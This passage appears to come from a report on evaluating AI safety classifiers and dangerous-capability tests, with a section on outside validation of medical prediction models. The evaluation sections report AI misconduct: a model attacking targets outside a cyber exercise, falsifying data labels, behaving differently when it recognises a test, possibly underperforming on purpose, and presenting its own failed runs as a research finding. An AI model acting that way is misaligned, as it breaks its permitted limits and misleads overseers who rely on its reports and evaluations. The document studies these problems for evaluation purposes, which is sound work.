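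Setting a threshold is also imprecise, because it depends on a few high-scoring prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold meant to flag 1% of them sits at about the tenth-highest score, which would change with a different 1,000 prompts. The true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. A 0.1% threshold would depend on a single prompt.

More examples help only if they resemble the traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail on two models. Its threshold raised no false alarms on 192 calibration cases for either model, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. The guardrail then flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies for one model and 35.9% for the other when the request templates and formats were different. The strict threshold had also reduced recall for the first model from 11 of 19 cases to one.

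### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair needs no labels. The developer scores a recent random sample of 100,000 conversations and sets the threshold at the 500th-highest score, which flags 0.5% of the sample. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, only about ten in the sample will be, so the threshold also flags almost exactly 0.5% of the harmless conversations.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had to adjust the threshold of Google's mammogram-reading system in British hospitals. The system kept its AUROC of 0.98, but with a threshold based on 2016 data, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another in 2023. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the shares fell to 6.7% and 10%. Results varied so much from week to week that drift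 was hard to see.

Resetting the threshold on unlabelled traffic goes wrong when harm becomes common. If misuse rose until 1% of the chatbot's traffic was harmful, there would be 10,000 harmful conversations a month but still only 5,000 alarms, so even a perfect classifier would miss half of them. Shire and Kim tested a reset that kept the flagged share of traffic constant across an update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% at the same time, recall fell to between 20.5% and 32.0%.

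A set of known harmless prompts avoids this problem. With 1,000 of them, Shire and Kim brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where they tried this. But stored prompts become less like the traffic as users change. A good compromise is to draw a fresh sample of traffic and have people remove any harmful conversations from among the highest-scoring ones before setting the threshold.

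Resetting the threshold often shows that high recall depended on too many false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe that caught 95.4% of attacks on Llama-2 with the old threshold but also flagged 20% of real users' harmless prompts. With false alarms kept near 5%, it caught 70.5%. At a 1% false alarm rate, none of the detectors that use a model's internals had average recall above 41.6%, although one had an average AUROC of 0.962.

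Sometimes each source of traffic needs its own threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reported that a single threshold flagged 23.5% of images from one machine and 5.0% from another. On the second machine, the single threshold caught 23 of 35 cancers, a threshold set for that machine caught 27, and radiologists had caught 33.

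The chatbot's classifier has the same limitation, because its two groups of scores now overlap more. Under the normal curves used above, resetting the false positive rate to 0.5% would leave recall at 50%. Restoring recall to 95% would produce about 175,000 false alarms a month.

### Recalibrating the scores

Some systems use the score as a probability, for example to decide which alarms a person reviews first. Recalibration corrects those probabilities by taking the calibration equation used earlier to measure overfitting and fitting a new intercept and slope to labelled data from the new setting.

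Changing the intercept shifts every score by the same amount in log odds, which is the natural correction when only the base rate has changed. Suppose a developer trained the chatbot's classifier on data that were half harmful, and it gives a conversation a 99% chance of being harmful. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, dividing the odds by about 10,000 gives a corrected probability of about 1%.

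The slope corrects scores that are too extreme or too moderate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart-disease model that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 on patients at an Austrian hospital, so its predictions were too high and too extreme. The researchers went further and re-estimated all the model's coefficients.

Experience with medical AI suggests that a model's probabilities often become inaccurate before its ranking of cases does. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration drifted in all of them, often before any detectable change in AUROC. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model of severe tooth loss whose AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850 between 2016 and 2024. Over the same period, actual cases fell from 101% to 79% of the number predicted.

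Unlike a threshold reset, recalibration needs labelled harmful cases. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for checking calibration in detail. Collecting 200 harmful conversations from the chatbot would take two months, even if somebody could find every one.

Recalibration with a positive slope also keeps the order of the scores, so if the developer adjusts the threshold to match, the classifier flags the same conversations as before. Neither repair can make the classifier detect a kind of harm that it now scores like harmless text. To detect that harm, the developer has to retrain the classifier on new examples or use a different one.

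### Estimating recall after deployment

To estimate recall on live traffic, a company has to know how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. It can label a random sample of the unflagged ones. If people read 3,000 and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1%, which still allows up to almost 1,000 misses among the roughly 980,000 unflagged conversations. With 70 hits, recall could be as low as 7%.

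The result is almost no help in deciding which of the two sets of figures is true. A sample of 3,000 would contain no misses about 98% of the time if the classifier had missed five harmful conversations, and 91% of the time if it had missed 30. To show that it had missed no more than about 30, people would have to read more than 90,000 conversations without finding a miss.

Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter for toxic comments that was right on nearly 95% of comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They recommend labelling a sample stratified by score:

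1. Score the unflagged conversations with a classifier, preferably a different one from the filter, and sort them into bins by score.
2. Have people label a small pilot sample from each bin.
3. Spend the remaining labels mainly on bins that are large or contain a mixture of harmful and harmless cases. The ideal number for a bin is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $N_h$ is its size and $p_h$ its harmful share.
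4. Scale up the misses found in each bin and add them:

$$\text{misses} \approx \sum_h N_h \frac{m_h}{n_h} \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Here $m_h$ is the number of misses among the $n_h$ conversations labelled in bin $h$. If the classifier used for scoring is poor, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because people supply the labels. Wei and colleagues found that the best version needed as few as half as many labels as random sampling. Estimating the miss rate to within 20% of its value put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

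In their data, 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic. The chatbot's misses are more than a thousand times rarer, so the method gives a less complete answer. This is a plausible result from 3,000 labels, if a second classifier ranks most of the 30 misses near the top:

| Second classifier's score | Unflagged conversations | Labelled | Misses found | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
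| Highest | 2,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 24 | 16 to 36 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 54 |
| Lowest | 960,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2,900 |

The estimated recall is 70 out of 94, or 74%. The top bin alone shows that recall is probably no higher than 81%, which is enough to reject the developer's claim of 95%. A random sample would probably have found nothing. But the labels can't rule out many misses in the lowest bin, where finding a single miss would add 960 to the estimated number of misses. The second classifier should therefore work differently from the first, so that the two are less likely to miss the same conversations.

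*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) refines this method by picking suspicious cases within each bin more often than others, then giving each label less weight the more likely its case was to be picked. On a digit-recognition task with a 1% error rate and 100 labels, the estimate's average squared error was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. The gain was much smaller on some other datasets, and it can disappear when the scores predict the errors poorly.

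The company knows the exact number of hits only if reviewers check every alarm. If they check a random 1,000 of the 20,000 alarms, they will find only about three or four of the 70 hits, so the flagged conversations need stratified sampling too.

Labelling errors can badly distort any of these estimates. If people wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations will include about three that are wrongly counted as misses. Scaling up to all unflagged conversations turns those three into nearly 1,000 estimated misses, when the true number is 30. A second person should check every apparent miss before it enters the calculation.

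## Adjusting dangerous-capability results in both directions

Lowering a score to allow for shrinkage on new data is cautious for a probe or a guardrail model, but it can understate the danger when the score measures a dangerous capability. Suppose a model scores 55% on a test with a danger threshold of 60%. A developer who routinely subtracts 10 points would report 45%, making the model look safer without any evidence that it is.

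Some errors put the score above the model's real ability and others put it below:

| Makes the model look more capable | Makes the model look less capable |
|---|---|
| Test items or solutions in its training data | Weak prompting and poor tools |
| Questions it can guess or solve by a shortcut | Small limits on time, text or attempts |
| Narrow tasks that leave out the hard parts of real work | Refusals |
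| | Deliberate underperformance |

If a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, only errors that understate its capability can make the claim false. Leaked answers raise the score, so a model that stays below the threshold with them would also stay below it without them. Errors that overstate capability matter when someone claims that the model can do it, and a mistake there usually leads to an unnecessary safeguard.

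Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance. It assumes that the model is trying, but developers can't yet reliably tell when a model underperforms on purpose.

### Old and new software flaws

ExploitBench is a public test in which AI agents try to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspects that Astra's exposure to historical flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

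OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores of Astra and its predecessor on both:

| Model | Older flaws | New flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

It would be wrong to read Astra's 61-point gap as the size of the contamination, because the two tests use different scoring. On the older flaws, a model gets full credit if any of five attempts lets it run its own code, and partial credit for lesser progress. Astra got full credit on all 41, so partial credit can't explain the gap, but the five attempts might. The 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since a simple count out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%. If Astra always succeeds on some new flaws and never on the others, five attempts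 would still give 39%. If all the flaws are equally hard, five attempts would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 92\%$$

The difference in scoring could therefore account for between 0 and 53 points of the gap. Contamination and harder targets account for the rest, and OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not permit a full attack.

Contamination can also hide progress. On the older flaws, Astra's score is only 1.3 times Sol's, because Sol's score left little room for improvement. On the new ones, Astra's score is seven times Sol's, or about three times after OpenAI relaxed a limit that had lowered Sol's score. A company that watches for sudden jumps in scores on a leaked test could miss a jump in capability.

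Astra is dangerous even though its benchmark score was inflated. While working on the new flaws, it found and used two that were previously unknown. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas. Astra built working attacks on both, and OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. One verified attack on a current system is better evidence of a capability than any benchmark average, but the attack still needs checking. Astra's first browser attack, built after 29 hours, worked on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

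### Clues and lucky guesses

OpenAI has retired a biology test in which the model had to identify which of five designed proteins bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the instructions didn't include this fact. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained "single_true".

If a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right set, random guessing among all 31 possible sets succeeds 3% of the time. The clue that there is only one binder raises this to 20%, even for a model that knows no biology. The danger line on this test was 30%.

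Astra itself scored 0.0%, which is worse than naming a single protein at random would have done. It may have named several proteins each time, or none. Whatever the reason, a score below chance is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

The answer format determines how much guessing can raise a score. On a virology test by the nonprofit SecureBio, a correct answer must identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, so a blind guess is right at most 7% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as short-answer questions, which makes a correct guess very unlikely.

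Automated grading creates another shortcut. OpenAI is also retiring a DNA design test graded by an AI model that predicts how strongly proteins bind to a sequence. A tested model might have scored higher because its designs were better or because it had learned to mimic the grader's mistakes. OpenAI's newer tests compare the tested model's predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements.

### From small tasks to real work

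Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how much a model's success rate depends on the kind of task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, gave Astra 22 small, well-defined challenges in three areas. Astra's average success rate was 100% in two areas and 52% in the third, which tested evading detection. It solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

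The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

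In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported 65% for both previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Their index scores were also close, at 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Similar index scores therefore accompanied equal performance in this pair but a 17-point difference in the next. An index can hide such differences because it averages over subjects. For example, Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower in software engineering, where Astra had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167.

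Two pairs are too few to establish a typical error, but they show that a general index is a poor substitute for a direct test of a dangerous skill, and that relying on one can lead to overestimates or underestimates. Someone who had tested only GPT-6.2 Astra and assumed that Fable 5.2 was equally capable would have underestimated Fable.

These percentages are shares of a grading checklist, so 65% doesn't mean that a model finished 65% of the jobs. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found an even wider gap between criteria met and tasks fully completed on another set of office tasks. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of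 the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Epoch's average leaves out some successes, however, because the team dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

How much the missing third reduces the danger depends on the user. An expert can repair a flawed plan, but a novice may not notice the flaw. A test that requires the model to finish the work without human help can therefore understate how much the model would help a skilled attacker, even if it is accurate for a novice.

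Some of the gap between benchmarks and real work may come from familiarity with public tests. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, extended a public benchmark of professional tasks with new ones:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
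| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder tasks could explain why all five models scored lower, but they less easily explain why Fable 5 went from last place to first. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests mislead, and none of these tasks is dangerous, so the figures are at most weak evidence of how models might score on a private version of a capability test.

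### Refusals

A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will fail many questions on a dangerous-capability test whether or not it knows the answers. OpenAI reports Astra's biology results twice, once with refusals as failures and once with refusals as successes. SecureBio's own method leaves out the refused questions. The middle column applies that method to OpenAI's figures, taking the difference between the two published scores as the share that Astra refused:

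| Test | Danger line | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 86% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57% | 63.5% |

The choice of method changes the verdict only in the third row. The scores on that 60-question test correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting the refusals as failures would have put Astra 17 points below the danger line. But refusing doesn't remove Astra's knowledge, and a user who got past the refusals might obtain it.

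Leaving out refused questions overstates a model's capability if those questions are harder than the rest. Counting them as successes gives an upper limit that rises whenever a company trains its model to refuse more. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to this effect. OpenAI also uses probes to identify the refusals, so any errors in the probes carry over into the capability score.

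A more direct solution is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a danger line of 0.60. On a test of virus–host interactions, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a line of 0.75. Removing refusals made little difference on either test, and the lower score on the protein test may be due to chance. When the claim is that a model falls below the danger line, it is sensible to use the higher of the two scores, as OpenAI does in its table for the protein test.

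Outsiders often have no helpful-only version of a model to test. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three comparisons in biology and medicinal chemistry because those models refuse most of the questions. The refusals provide almost no information about what the models know.

### Time, tools and attempts

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new software flaws when runs were limited to 300 turns. With fewer limits and otherwise similar settings, it scored 11.5%, about twice as high, so the first score understated its capability.

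Allowing more attempts can also raise a score. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. If Sol's attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have reached 96% within four attempts. It evidently fails many of the same tasks every time, so a developer can't calculate the gain from extra attempts using only the single-attempt score.

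Whether to use the average or the best of several attempts depends on the threat. An attacker who can test an exploit privately needs only one success. If every failed attempt might alert the victim, the average is more relevant.

Larger budgets don't always raise scores. When OpenAI removed a six-hour limit from another cyber test, ExploitGym, it found little effect because the models were fast enough to finish within the limit. Adding a standard bonus for better elicitation would therefore be as arbitrary as applying a standard discount. It is better to raise one limit at a time until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the developer can run, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

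The effect of tools is harder to separate from that of the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared. But the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, so the increase reflects changes in both the models and the scaffolding. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to run the old model with the new scaffolding.

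Irregular's tests of Astra show why a failure to find an ability should be interpreted carefully. Without access to the public internet, Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges and made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's experts gave it web access, up to 64 helper agents and more than a day of running time, it broke into a hardened browser. The targets may have differed as well as the resources, but anyone who had concluded from Irregular's result that Astra couldn't attack hardened software would still have been wrong.

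The numbers alone were reason to doubt that claim. With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. The difficulty labels were also an imperfect guide to Astra's abilities, since it solved 39% of the challenges labelled Hard but only 30% of those labelled Medium.

### When a model recognises the test

In what looks like a test, a model may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if nothing real appears to be at stake. Two groups that tested Astra for OpenAI ran into these opposite problems.

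Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

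The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where the internet appeared to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the 12% rate overstates the danger in real use. The institute doesn't yet know whether suspecting a simulation affects what Astra does, and is running further experiments.

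These tests measured what a model chooses to do. In a test of ability, recognising the test affects the score only if it changes how the model approaches the task. How often a model mentions being tested therefore doesn't measure how much to correct its score.

One way to check whether test awareness affects results is to compare cases where a model's reasoning mentions being tested with cases where it doesn't. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its past coding tasks with simulated tools and flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol, and still had about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed the tasks where either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test. Test awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the difference, but this method can't detect unwritten awareness.

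Making the test more realistic deals with both kinds. OpenAI showed another model pairs of records, one from a real task and one from a replay, and asked it to pick the genuine one. It picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

### How METR weighed weak evidence

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models would pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the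 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

This last doubt matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if it would probably have appeared even when the risk was high. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, and that an assessment is reassuring 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it is reassuring only 10% of the time when the risk is high, a reassuring result lowers the reviewer's probability to about 1%. If it is reassuring 80% of the time when the risk is high, the probability falls only to about 9%.

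METR's conclusion depends on a claim about what the models can't do, so anything that hides ability would weaken it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that they may recognise tests more often, and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Each stronger model also requires a new argument that its capabilities are limited.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. A later METR team had access to extensive private data when it reviewed a different section, on the use of AI to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed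 Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore correctly judge that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe while mistakenly placing it below a warning threshold.

### The uncertainty of a score on 40 tasks

Chance alone can put a score on the wrong side of a line. Suppose a model solves 22 of 40 tasks, or 55%, and the danger line is 60%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is

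$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40}} = 0.079$$

or about 8 points. But capability tests often contain families of related tasks, such as several attacks on the same program. A model that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others, so each task adds less information. With $m$ tasks per family and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same family, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For eight families of five and a correlation of 0.3:

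$$0.079 \times \sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.3} = 0.117$$

or about 12 points. The 40 tasks are worth only about 18 independent ones.

| | Independent tasks | Eight families of five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 8 points | 12 points |
| 95% interval around 55% | 40% to 70% | 32% to 78% |
| Chance that the true score is above 60% | 26% | 33% |
| Highest score that would show, with 95% confidence, that the model is below 60% | 47% | 41% |

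(The third row assumes that all true scores were equally plausible beforehand. With only eight families, a more careful calculation widens the interval to about 27% to 83%.)

A score 5 points below the line is therefore almost no evidence that the model's true score is below it. The model would have to score as low as about 41%, or 16 of the 40 tasks, before the developer could rule out a true score of 60% with reasonable confidence.

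Writing more tasks in the same eight families would barely reduce the standard error. It would stay near 10 points even with unlimited tasks, because the model might happen to be good or bad at those particular families. Using forty families of five tasks each would reduce it to about 5 points. Rerunning the same tasks averages out the luck in individual runs but doesn't make the tasks more representative.

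Nobody knows the correlation in advance. A simple alternative is to calculate one score per family, then divide the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of families. In the example, a standard deviation of 33 points between eight families gives the same 12 points.

Published tests can have this structure on a larger scale. SRE-Bench's 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. Astra's score of 88.0% has a standard error of 2 percentage points if the tasks are treated as independent. If results on tasks from the same program had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be more than 4 points.

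The danger line can be uncertain as well. For the published laboratory protocols, OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores, so it depends on roughly the fourth-best score. A different group of 19 scientists could have moved it by several points.

### Separate adjustments for contamination and elicitation

The developer in the example can now look for errors in each direction. Suppose ten of the 40 tasks have published solutions and the other 30 are private. The developer compares the two groups, then reruns the private tasks with a helpful-only version of the model, better tools and a larger budget:

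| Test | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original settings | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Tasks with published solutions | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Private tasks | 14 of 30 | 47% |
| Private tasks, stronger elicitation | 19 of 30 | 63% |

Adjusting for contamination lowers the result by up to 8 points, from 55% to 47%. This adjustment could be zero, because the published tasks may be easier than the private ones. Adjusting for elicitation raises the result by 17 points (before rounding), from 47% to 63%. The developer measures this increase on the private tasks because better elicitation can't improve a model's result on a task it already solves from memory.

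A routine discount for contamination would have lowered the reported score to 47%, apparently well below the 60% threshold. With stronger elicitation, the same model scores above the threshold. The 30 private tasks come from only six families, so the standard error is now about 13 points and the true score could still be on either side. But the results no longer support the claim that the model falls below the threshold, and a cautious developer would apply the safeguards meant for models above it.

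Reporting only the net increase of 8 points would hide the separate adjustments for contamination and elicitation. Readers need the contamination adjustment to judge whether the model is definitely dangerous. They need the elicitation adjustment, but not the contamination one, to judge whether it is definitely safe. The published figures should therefore include both adjustments, with the settings and number of tasks behind each.

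Users may also find better prompts and tools after release than the developer did before it. If the previous model's score rose by 6 points within a year for this reason, the developer can add a similar margin to the upper estimate for the new model. That margin is a guess based on one earlier model, so it belongs on a separate line from the measured adjustments.

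## What outside validation of medical models has found

One earlier model is weak evidence of how the next will perform, but AI safety researchers rarely have much more. Medicine has the largest record of testing models on new data. For decades, researchers have published formulas that estimate a patient's risk of death or disease, and others have tested many of them on patients from other hospitals, countries and periods.

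### How much heart-disease models lose

A group at Tufts Medical Center keeps a registry of 1,382 models that predict outcomes such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths after heart surgery. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, looked for every published test of these models on new patients. They screened 54,086 citations and found 2,030 such tests, but found none for 58% of the models.

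The median AUROC was 0.77 in the original data and 0.73 in the new data. The median loss was 11.1% of above-chance performance.

According to the paper's abstract, 81% of the tests gave a lower AUROC than the original study, but this figure looks wrong. If 81% had fallen, the upper quartile of the changes would be a loss, but the paper reports it as a gain of 2.7%. Only 1,147 tests had both an old and a new AUROC, and the AUROC fell in 795 of them (69%). The 81% apparently comes from counting tests with a missing score as falls.

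Clinicians also graded how closely the new patients resembled the original ones. They compared where the patients came from, who was eligible, which treatment they received, in what period, and how long the researchers followed them:

| Resemblance to the original patients | Tests | Median AUROC | Median change in above-chance performance | Middle half of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% |
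| Related | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% |
| Distantly related | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% |

A model that starts at 0.77 would fall to about 0.72 if it had the median loss from tests on distantly related patients. A quarter of those tests had losses large enough to take it below 0.66.

The grades took a lot of expert work and still leave most of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation is chance, because the median test included only 68 patients who had the outcome. Steyerberg's simulations suggest that, with samples of that size, the middle half of the changes would extend about 8 points either side of the median even if every model lost the same amount. The actual spread is about twice that for related patients and more for distant ones.

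After Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, models still performed 9.8 points worse on distantly related patients than on closely related ones. On patients in the middle category, "related", they performed only 1.3 points worse than on closely related ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a drop on distant populations than for a steady decline as populations become less similar.

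A single model's performance can vary widely between datasets. The logistic EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 tests. CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc, two scores for the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, originally had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.61. Their medians on new data were 0.65 and 0.66, so the large original difference was almost no help to doctors in choosing between them.

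### One team's tests of 104 models

A review of the literature depends on which tests people chose to run and publish. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, also at Tufts, avoided this by running their own tests in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022). They applied 104 of the registry's models to patient records from public clinical trials, for a total of 158 tests. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median loss of above-chance performance was 49%, far more than in the published tests.

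Part of the reason is that trials admit a narrow range of patients. The mix of patients, or case mix, affects AUROC even when a model predicts every patient's risk exactly. Suppose half of a group have a 5% risk of dying and half have a 45% risk. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.77. In a second group, where half have a 20% risk and half have a 30% risk, its AUROC would be 0.57, because the patients who die have similar risks to those who survive.

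To separate the two causes, Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUROC that each model would have had on the new patients if all its predictions were correct. This is called the model-based C-statistic:

$$C_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)\, I(p_i > p_j)}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk of patient $i$, so $p_i(1-p_j)$ is the chance that patient $i$ has the outcome and patient $j$ doesn't. The function $I$ is 1 when $i$ has the higher prediction, 0 when $j$ does and one half for a tie. The formula uses no actual outcomes. A gap between the original AUROC and $C_{\text{model}}$ comes from case mix, and a gap between $C_{\text{model}}$ and the observed AUROC comes from errors in the model.

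By this method, case mix caused about half of the loss. In the Tufts group's final report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, the median loss after removing the effect of case mix was 11% for related patients and 33% for distantly related ones. The 11% is close to the 9% in published tests, but the 33% is about twice the published 17%.

Calibration was also poor. The median calibration slope was 0.64, so the predicted risks were much too extreme. The typical error was about half the average risk, so if 10% of patients died, the predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

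Errors of this size can make a model worse than having none. Gulati and colleagues measured this with net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the risk at which a doctor would treat. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. The researchers called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever was better. They then corrected the models in three ways and checked again:

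| Treatment threshold | Harmful as published | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All coefficients refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average risk | 55% | 49% | 19% | 17% |
| The average risk | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twice the average risk | 44% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Any point from half to twice | 91% | 73% | 53% | 48% |

The bottom row is a harsh standard, as the researchers concede, because a model fails if it does badly at just one threshold, which might be one that nobody uses. The corrections probably look somewhat better than they are, since the team apparently fitted and tested them on the same patients. The table still shows why recalibration matters when costs fix the threshold in advance. A hospital that treats everyone above a 10% risk can't move the threshold to compensate for a model's errors, so it has to correct the predicted risks.

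### Whether better methods reduce the loss

PROBAST is a checklist of 20 questions for judging whether a study's methods are likely to distort its results. Venema, Wessler and colleagues made a short form of it, which the Tufts group used to rate 556 of the cardiovascular models. As *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports, 529 of them (95%) had a high risk of bias and only 20 had a low one. The median loss on new data was 12% for the high-risk models and 0.9% for the low-risk ones. (The report prints the middle half of the low-risk results as −6.2% to −4.2%, which can't be right because it excludes the median. The second figure has probably lost its plus sign.)

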